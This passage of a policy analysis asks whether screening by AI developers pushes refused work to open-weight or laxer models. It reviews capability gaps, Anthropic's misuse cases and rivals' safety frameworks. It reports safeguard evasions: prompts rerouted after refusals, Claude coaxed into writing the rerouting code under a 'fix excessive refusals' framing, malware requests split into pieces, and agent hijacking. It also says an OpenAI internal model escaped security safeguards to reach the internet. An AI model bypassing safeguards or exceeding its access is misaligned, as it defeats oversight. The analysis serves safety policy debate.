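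Studies of policing suggest the same. Five evaluations of extra policing at crime hot spots looked for displacement, and none found that much crime moved immediately into the surrounding areas. Four found signs that crime fell there too. But researchers can miss offenders who go further away or switch to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting. They would find it just as hard to detect someone who moves from a hosted model to a private copy of an open-weight one.

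Applying the method to AI would require a control group that the screen doesn't affect. An outer ring can't serve as the control when every model is equally easy to reach, but an unaffected field of research can. The stem cell study used RNAi this way, and a study of Fable 5's biology screen could use mathematics.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Restriction | What moved | How quickly | What stopped |
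| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US limits on stem cell funding | Work to private and state funding, and some to joint projects abroad | Recovery began after about three years | Over half of expected US output in 2002–2003, very little by 2007 |
| National limits on stem cell research | Unknown | Unknown | Much of the restrictive countries' expected output |
| US rules on pathogens | Nobody measured movement abroad | Unknown | Some careers and collections, but total output grew |
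| US controls on encryption exports | Sales, and some companies' development work | Within a few years | Unknown |
| Local crime prevention | Some crime to other places, targets, methods or times | Varied | On average, more than moved to other places |

The restrictions on encryption are the closest match for screening of work that an open-weight model can do. Programmers in Germany could use published encryption methods without the US government's permission, just as anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it without its developer's permission. Both are software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Refused work can move even faster than encryption did, because the replacement model already exists and nobody has to found a company to supply it.

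Work that needs the most capable hosted models is more like stem cell research. Around 2001, only a few laboratories knew how to isolate the cells and keep them alive, so Americans looking for foreign partners had few choices. If the leading developer refuses a researcher, that researcher may also find few models that are as good. Nobody can quickly produce another such model, because training one takes thousands of scarce chips. Skilled people can move, and the encryption companies showed that employers can also hire them where they already live, but they still need the chips.

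The need for physical materials slowed stem cell and pathogen research, but it doesn't slow research on AI itself in the same way. It still matters in biology, where a team with a plan from an unscreened model may have to order DNA from a manufacturer that screens its customers.

The stem cell case also suggests that restrictions affect people with little money the most. This may be true of frontier AI research, since a large developer can use its own models without the limits it places on customers. It is probably not true of smaller tasks, because a researcher can get an answer to a refused question from an open-weight model for a few cents.

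Because research takes time to recover, any single measurement is misleading. American stem cell research produced less than half of the expected work in 2003 but had almost fully recovered by 2007. A displacement rate for AI could likewise look low in the first month after a developer tightens its screen and much higher a year later, once researchers have found and tested a replacement.

Of these studies, only those on crime measured the harm that the restriction was meant to prevent. The others counted papers, products or dollars. This matters less for stem cell research. Its opponents objected to destroying embryos, which they would have considered just as bad abroad, so displacement could not have exceeded the break-even rate. It can exceed that rate when dangerous AI projects move to places with weaker controls.

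## How much weaker the controls are at the destination

Someone who moves a dangerous project from Claude to an open-weight model escapes Anthropic's monitoring but has to use a model that is several months behind. The ratio *rₐ*/*r₀* measures the net effect as how many times more dangerous the project is at the destination than at home. The worked examples on break-even rates mostly assumed a ratio of four.

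For a single dangerous project, the ratio is roughly:

*rₐ*/*r₀* = (*a* × *s*) / (1 − *m*)

- *a* is the chance that the replacement model agrees to help.
- *s* is the project's chance of success with the replacement model, divided by its chance of success with the hosted model.
- *m* is the chance that the hosted model's developer would have noticed the project later and stopped it, for example by closing the account.

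The formula leaves out the hosted model's refusals because the objection compares strict screening with lighter screening, under which the hosted model would have helped with the project. A test in which Claude refuses every dangerous request and a Chinese model refuses none would show that *a* is 1, but it wouldn't measure *s* or *m*.

The evidence on all three quantities comes from tests of models and investigations of users' requests. None of it concerns withheld papers. For those, the destination's review of finished work would matter more than its model's refusals.

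### What a developer gives up by releasing a model

The loss of control depends on where the work goes, and an open-weight model on a private computer is the extreme case.

| Destination | Who can read the requests | Who can remove the safeguards | What can happen after misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another developer's hosted model | That developer | That developer | It can close the account, tighten the filter or withdraw the model |
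| An open-weight model on a cloud service | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company can close the account |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machines | Only the user | The user | The developer can do nothing |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses monitoring, filters and bans when it releases a model's weights, because all three require control over access. It adds that users can often reverse a model's training to refuse. A developer can fix a serious fault in a hosted model for every user, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a corrected version, and users can keep the faulty one.

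Banning a user can achieve little once the work runs elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, who used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account, which ended the programming help but did not stop the system's deployment, because the finished system used local models on the customer's own machines.

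Developers of hosted models also miss a lot of misuse. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into small pieces. So *m* is well below 1 for careful users, though nobody outside the developers can estimate it.

### Refusals and hijacked agents

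In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used after its break-in. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, as a private user would, and compared it with American hosted models with their usual public safeguards.

According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that required it to develop a working attack on a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

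SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found even fewer refusals when it tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused no offensive-cyber or dual-use biology task, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, had no stated harmful purpose.

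For security work, then, *a* is close to 1 even with the safeguards in place. For biology it may start lower, but CAISI notes that it tested only what users can get by prompting, and that people who run the model themselves can remove the refusals. CAISI also graded how fully GLM-5.2 answered the biology questions, not whether the answers were right, so some of the detailed answers may have been useless.

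Harmless research displaced by strict screening faces a different danger, because attackers can take over a research agent by planting instructions in the papers and web pages it reads. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software devised new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the American hosted models. A laboratory that moves its research from an American hosted model to GLM-5.2 may therefore run a somewhat higher risk of having its results stolen.

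### Who has to report misuse

A developer that hosts its models can warn others about what it sees. Anthropic passed its findings to governments and other AI companies. It says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that its own platform may have been misused for biological weapons. Such reports are therefore new even among the strictest developers, and each company decides how much to disclose.

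California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU AI Act places a similar duty on developers of the most capable models. A developer that offers an open-weight model in those places may have the same legal duties, but it can't report misuse it never sees, and it will usually hear of an incident only from the victim or the press.

### The gap in general ability

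*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the newest general measurement, dated December 3, 2026. For each leading open-weight model, it identifies when a public proprietary model first scored as high on a common index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the measurement. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

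Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. A refused user who wants an open-weight model can choose an American one over a Chinese one, but would currently be another three months behind.

The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. It likens this to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

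### The gap in automated research

For automated research, the closest available measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. The organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's data and puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind.

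In Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so their 4.4-month lead over open-weight models lets them handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When a closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, an open-weight model can do a task of about seven hours half the time. The task length for open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months, but such short trends are a weak basis for a forecast, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI.

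CAISI's tests suggest that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by more on long practical work than on exam questions. On graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 percent. On a test that required rewriting whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had kept the second test private, so developers could not have trained their models on it. An automated research project looks much more like the second test, so a project that moves to an open-weight model may lose more capability than the exam scores suggest.

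### The gap in security and biology

The most detailed measurements are in security. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched hosted models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a model from almost seven months earlier in simulated attacks on whole networks. Most of the open-weight models AISI tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Its developer, Zhipu, published more favorable results, in which GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. Barry's index is a better guide to overall ability than one test on which GLM-5.3 did well, especially since Zhipu had trained it specifically to find flaws.

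If Barry's lag is counted back from the August release, GLM-5.3 was at the level of early 2026, before the April jump by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which was one of the largest AISI has seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump as quickly.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests that British and American testers ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it was less successful than the best models. The first test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In the second, models had to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into attacks. The best models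 gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

Much less is known about biology. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every other model it had tested on practical virology questions. A hosted model was therefore ahead in spring 2026, but the result doesn't show by how many months. AISI says its cyber results shouldn't be used to draw conclusions about other fields. In the one-question comparison by Constantinides and Quick, open-weight models kept up with Claude Opus 5, but only at summarising literature.

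The gap between open and proprietary models may grow in biology. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative expects data shortages to widen it. A company that pays for its own experiments can train on results that nobody else has, whereas most computer code is available to everyone.

### What the gap is worth

Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable public hosted models completed it in six and seven of ten. For this kind of attack, *s* is therefore about 0.15. The table shows the ratio *rₐ*/*r₀* for this value and two others, assuming the replacement model always agrees to help.

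| Relative chance of success (*s*) | Hosted developer would never stop the project | It would stop half of such projects | It would stop 90% of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

With *s* at 0.15, moving the project raises its expected harm only if the hosted developer would later have stopped more than 85 percent of such projects. That rate would be hard to reach, given how often determined users have got past Anthropic's safeguards. For work that both models do equally well, any monitoring by the hosted developer makes the destination more dangerous. If the developer would have caught half of the projects, the ratio is 2, and a screen that only stops projects backfires once more than half of them move elsewhere.

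So no single ratio fits all dangerous work. The ratio of four used in the earlier examples is plausible for tasks that open-weight models already do well, but much too high for attacks that only the newest hosted models can complete.

Repeated attempts weaken the protection that a capability gap gives. A model with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, about the same as the best hosted models have in a single attempt. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms, but failed attempts on a real network might alert the defenders. Repetition also helps much less when a model can't do the task at all, as with Kimi K3's 41 failures.

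The other is time, because a four-month gap protects against a particular harm only if causing it requires a model less than four months old. Once an open-weight model can do the job, *s* for that job rises towards 1 and stays there, because nobody can recall the weights. AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best hosted models to find and fix weaknesses before open-weight models catch up.

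The software around a model can also narrow the gap. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), the Cambridge computer scientist Hanna Foerster argues that much of the danger lies in this software, called a harness, which lets a model run code and use files. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models it tested because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

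### Restrictions on Chinese developers

Chinese developers, the usual example of an unrestricted destination, do have some restrictions. When Zhipu (also called Z.ai) announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that only selected security partners got access, in controlled environments, while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a narrower limit, on the model's sensitive exploit features. It quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

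Two weeks is also the longest that the Linux kernel team holds back a finished fix, so the delay gave maintainers time to repair some of the flaws that Zhipu had already reported. Zhipu's models had found 2,436 such flaws in 269 open-source projects. But the delay did little to protect against flaws that other people would later find with the model. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used GLM-5.3 after the release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks.

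Since 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies that offer such services to the public in China to act against users who break the law, and to keep records and report to the authorities. These duties don't extend to copies of a model that people abroad download and run.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. An American biologist whom Claude refuses could therefore still use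 Kimi's website or download its current weights. The controls would affect displacement more if licensing delayed future open-weight releases, but the simpler procedure seems designed to avoid such delays.

China's economic planning agency said in November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards that applied before release could make open-weight models less dangerous, for instance by keeping hazardous material out of the training data, but they don't affect how much weaker the controls are until they exist.

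The strength of the controls depends more on the type of access than on the country. Moonshot can read the requests that reach its own service in China, refuse them and close accounts, but Amazon can do none of this for a copy of Ergo on a private computer in Ohio.

### Scientists who evaded Anthropic's blocks

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and its September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers bypassed that restriction to do worrying biology research. The report does not name the countries or institutions.

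The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. The application named civilian researchers, but a military institute was to host the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, and hid where their requests came from. The platform's developer had added a fallback that sent prompts to a competitor's model when Claude refused them.

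Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and got Claude to write much of the code by presenting the change as a fix for excessive refusals. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its results.

This case is unusually valuable because most of the evidence on switching concerns harmless work. It shows that refused requests for potentially dangerous research do move, that this can happen automatically, and that a single ban may add little to *m*.

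In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic judges that these models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The move to weaker models lowered *s* without sending the researcher to a competitor.

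The classifiers interfered much less with the other three cases. In one, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour. It was on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, and its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two cases involved research on venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let most of this work through. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and a viral protein vague in progress reports.

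Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and only some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five cases meant harm.

These users could have downloaded an open-weight model openly and legally. Many went to considerable trouble to use Claude instead, presumably because it was better for their work. Some users will evidently put up with stricter safeguards to get a stronger model, which should keep the displacement rate down for as long as open-weight models are weaker. The cases can't show how many will, because Anthropic sees only the people who come to Claude. Also, in three of the five cases, the users had to get around the regional block but met little resistance from the safety screen.

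The chikungunya platform also shows that users can divide a project between models instead of switching entirely. Its users kept Claude for the work it would do and used another model for the rest. Suppose a project has ten stages, and the hosted model succeeds at each 95 percent of the time and the replacement 80 percent. The chance of completing the whole project is 60 percent with the hosted model and 11 percent with the replacement. If the hosted model refuses only two stages and the user moves just those to the replacement, the chance is 42 percent. The value of *s* is then 0.71 instead of 0.18, so the capability gap gives much less protection than tests of single models suggest.

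Sometimes users don't know which model is answering them. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. It accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some of its own customers. Both companies compete with Anthropic, but if its account is right, some people who chose a Chinese model were still subject to Claude's screening. Moonshot also saved some of the exchanges to train its own models. According to Anthropic, a model trained this way can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either.

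## Whether a developer should loosen its screening because others are looser

Even if people take refused work to less strict developers or countries, a developer may still be wrong to loosen its screening. Some leading laboratories have nevertheless made parts of their safety policies depend on what their rivals do. These policies cover training models, releasing them and answering requests, but not withholding papers. They show how companies reason about less strict rivals, but they don't measure how much refused work moves elsewhere.

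### Anthropic's policy change

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes, committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models became more dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment in February. Anthropic's reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

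Anthropic did not extend this reasoning to its screening for chemical and biological weapons. It promises that, whatever its rivals do, it will maintain or improve the protections that stop people with basic technical training from getting significant help with such weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, exemptions for trusted users, and constant testing for ways around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps both the argument about pausing and the promise about weapons.

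The likely reason for the difference is that a long pause could make a developer lose its place among the leaders, which Anthropic believes its safety research depends on. A screen that refuses about one request in 2,000, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, harms a developer very little by comparison. The argument against one developer pausing alone is therefore a weak reason to loosen a precise screen.

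Anthropic promises less for automated research. The policy sets a threshold for models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue convincingly that users, thieves backed by powerful states, and its own staff could not readily use it to cause a catastrophe. But it does not promise to meet this standard alone.

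Anthropic does promise to delay such a model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all its competitors can already make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

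In November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January to work on safety and security, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he proposes for everyone.

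A developer can evidently slow down for a while without a rule that forces it to. But the delay was a mild test of the fear behind the policy change. Six weeks, the minimum Nolan gives, is short compared with the roughly four months by which open-weight models trail. OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, so Anthropic was not entirely alone.

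### Defence and criticism of the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended it at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), summarises his and the company's case. Karnofsky does not expect enough regulation to hold rivals back during a pause. He also says that some of the security standards a developer would need are not currently possible. The third argument is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to conclude that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because it would then have faced very costly safeguards or a pause.

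Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They think being honest about constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, and they note that the promise was never absolute. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version extended this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models, including unreleased ones it uses for large-scale autonomous research.

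Their main worry about other developers is that some of the eleven companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The two researchers also think a pause would have credibly signaled danger and could have prompted governments to deal with the lack of coordination.

The effect of a pause depends on what evidence the developer could show. For months or years, a company might be unable to show that its model is either safe or dangerous. A pause during that time could look like a false alarm and make the next warning less persuasive. A developer can refuse a request for help with a toxin without making such a case to the public, which is another reason to treat screening and pausing differently.

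Anthropic's promise also leaves out cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy removed its references to them, and the old policy had mentioned them only as an ability under assessment. Version 3.4 sets no cyber threshold either. Most known cases of people switching models after a refusal come from security work, so commercial pressure to loosen screening may be strongest there.

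### What OpenAI and Google allow themselves

When OpenAI updated its safety framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

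Checking overall risk is close to checking whether displacement exceeds the break-even rate, so an honest assessment would rule out many adjustments. The last condition is weaker than it sounds if "more protective" means more protective than the rival. It would stop developers from undercutting one another, but the others could still loosen their screening to just above the level of the least careful developer.

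The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* contained a similar reservation. Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI wrote its clause when using it would have been less risky. Its *Preparedness Framework* stated that even the company's most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. By September 2026, OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities. Capable open-weight models with weaker safeguards were already available, so OpenAI could arguably have invoked the clause, but its *Path to Astra* announced that the model needed stronger safeguards.

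According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company's new monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing. A rival that skipped such monitoring could charge less or run more experiments on the same chips.

### When every developer reasons the same way

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri examines this reasoning among governments. Each country drops safeguards because it fears that another will get ahead, and all of them end up more exposed. Abiri wrote before Anthropic changed its policy and was not discussing laboratories, but the same thing can happen between two competing developers.

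As an illustration, suppose developers A and B each have 50 million users and receive requests for help with 10 dangerous projects a year. A strict screen stops eight of the ten, and a loose screen stops none. If only one developer is strict, half of the projects it stops move to the other developer. If both are strict, people abandon the stopped projects. A developer that loosens its screen while its rival stays strict gains 10 million of the rival's users, mostly harmless ones who are tired of refusals.

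| Developer A | Developer B | A's users | B's users | Dangerous projects that go ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | Strict | 50 million | 50 million | 4 |
| Loose | Strict | 60 million | 40 million | 16 |
| Strict | Loose | 40 million | 60 million | 16 |
| Loose | Loose | 50 million | 50 million | 20 |

Whatever B does, A has 10 million more users if it loosens its screening than if it doesn't, and the same is true for B. But if both loosen, each still has the 50 million users it started with, and the number of dangerous projects rises from 4 to 20.

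Commercial reasons for loosening are easy to confuse with safety reasons. In the table, once B is loose, A has a good commercial reason to loosen too, because it would win back 10 million users, but it has no safety reason, because dangerous projects would rise from 16 to 20. While A stays strict, half of the projects it stops move to B, and the other half never happen.

A has a safety reason to loosen its screening only if B is much more dangerous. Suppose each project that goes ahead at B does three times as much harm, perhaps because B never checks for misuse afterwards. If B stays loose, total harm is 44 units when A is strict and 40 when A loosens, so A's strictness does make things worse. But if A stayed strict and B became strict too, total harm would fall to 8. That reduction of 36 units is nine times as large as the one from loosening A's screening.

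Some rivals will keep their screening loose whatever A does. A developer that is behind may welcome a strict leader as a chance to catch up, and nobody can tighten the screening on an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Against such a rival, A cannot get the best result in the table and has to choose between the last two rows. This is the strongest objection to treating the problem as one of mutual restraint, and it is close to Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. It still doesn't justify looser screening unless the danger from work that moves to rivals outweighs the benefit of stopping other work.

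Abiri argues that countries that loosen their rules for fear of falling behind won't gain a lasting lead. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, and concludes that countries should not give up permanent safety for a temporary advantage. But the same fact also weakens the case for strict screening. If rivals catch up within months, they can soon offer whatever a strict developer refuses to provide, so screening a new ability only briefly delays access to it.

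He also disputes that rules slow companies down much, and argues that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. His argument may hold for clear and stable rules, but it is less convincing for a screen that blocks most biology questions, because such a screen drives biologists away even if it works well for everyone else.

Laboratories can reply that Abiri's remedy is regulation, which no company can impose on its competitors. Anthropic agrees with much of his diagnosis, since it says that outside bodies should judge every developer's safety case and that countries should harmonise their rules. Williams and Freund conclude that if a company blames a lack of coordination, it should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing in early 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would require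 risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of AI development.

### Leads, cheap safeguards and reputation

Loosening is attractive in the table because it wins so many users. A developer whose model is far more capable than its rivals' gains less from loosening, because users put up with more refusals from a model they can't replace. Some of the scientists who evaded Anthropic's regional block evidently did so.

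A lead also makes strictness more effective. Suppose B screens loosely, but its models can complete only a quarter of the dangerous projects it accepts. If A stays strict, two projects succeed at A and 3.5 at B, for a total of 5.5, compared with 12.5 if A loosens. A leader that copies its weakest rival's screening therefore gives up most of the safety that its lead made possible. This is presumably why Anthropic promises more when it is ahead, but that promise lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.

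Safeguards that are more precise and drive away fewer users have a similar effect on incentives. If strict screening made A lose only 1 million users instead of 10 million, and a reputation for care attracted 2 million, A would do better by staying strict even if B did not. Reducing false positives is the most direct way to keep those users. It wins back harmless users without helping dangerous ones, and it would be worth doing even if no other developer existed.

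Amodei argues that such a reputation is more valuable than people think. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company but also to some extent for others. If he is right, a developer that loosens its screening loses some of its influence over other developers' screening, and the table doesn't include that loss.

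His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he gives no example that concerns screening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the mechanism exists but doubts that its benefits outweigh its harms. He argues that Anthropic, by competing for the lead, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its own safety practices are still far from good enough. He adds that applicants who want to fit in may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He objects to using the race to the top as a reason to build ever stronger models. But a developer that already has a strong model can set an example with its screening without speeding up AI development.

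A developer that loosens its screening should at least make the decision open to inspection. Anthropic's policy has a procedure for relying on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers already create. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of this argument, it must publish a comparison with competitors' abilities and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and an independent trust must also approve it. A developer that wants to relax its screening because strict screening pushes work elsewhere could follow the same steps and estimate how much dangerous work moves. Developers could also agree to keep their screening strict, provided they can check one another.

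### Who predicts displacement

Those who would gain from looser rules often warn most loudly about displacement. Abiri believes the argument for deregulation persists mainly because it is useful to companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. When the US government asked for advice on AI policy in March 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Several people who have drawn lessons from Hugging Face's experience sell security products or depend on open-weight models. Anthropic also had an interest in its own argument, since it earns its money from frontier models and benefits from no longer having to promise to pause them.

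But calls for restraint can also be profitable. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, complains that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat", because it protects the companies already at it. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after it announced its delay. The delay didn't frighten investors, though one day's price doesn't show that they welcomed the caution itself.

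People with a financial interest in a claim are sometimes right. An industry-backed group helped pay for the 1999 encryption survey, yet American export controls did help foreign sellers such as Brokat. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, especially about which work moves. A developer loses business when refusals drive customers away, whether or not their work is dangerous, so a count of lost customers doesn't measure the risk to the public.

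### "Someone else will do it"

Even when displacement is real, a developer can't justify helping with a dangerous project just because another would probably have helped instead. The claim that another would have helped is also often too strong. In the table, half of the people turned away give up, and in practice others lose time or have to use a weaker model.

Even if the claim were completely true, it wouldn't be a reason to loosen screening. If everyone a developer refused got the same help elsewhere just as quickly, the harm would be the same whether or not the developer refused. The developer could argue that refusing achieves nothing, but not that helping makes anyone safer.

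The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one example, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that when many small acts add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. The same reasoning applies when someone divides a dangerous project among ten developers' models. Each developer could say that its model's answer contributed too little to matter, but if that excuse worked for one developer, it would work for all ten.

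In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter changed the outcome, since the victim would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. Two developers that both help with the same weapon would be in a similar position.

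A 1973 example from Bernard Williams poses a harder problem for strict developers. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more zealously. If only results matter, it seems he should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out people's special responsibility for their own actions, and the damage to George if he must set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone worse would take his place. Someone who judges only by results can answer that George's clean conscience matters less than the lives his slower work might save.

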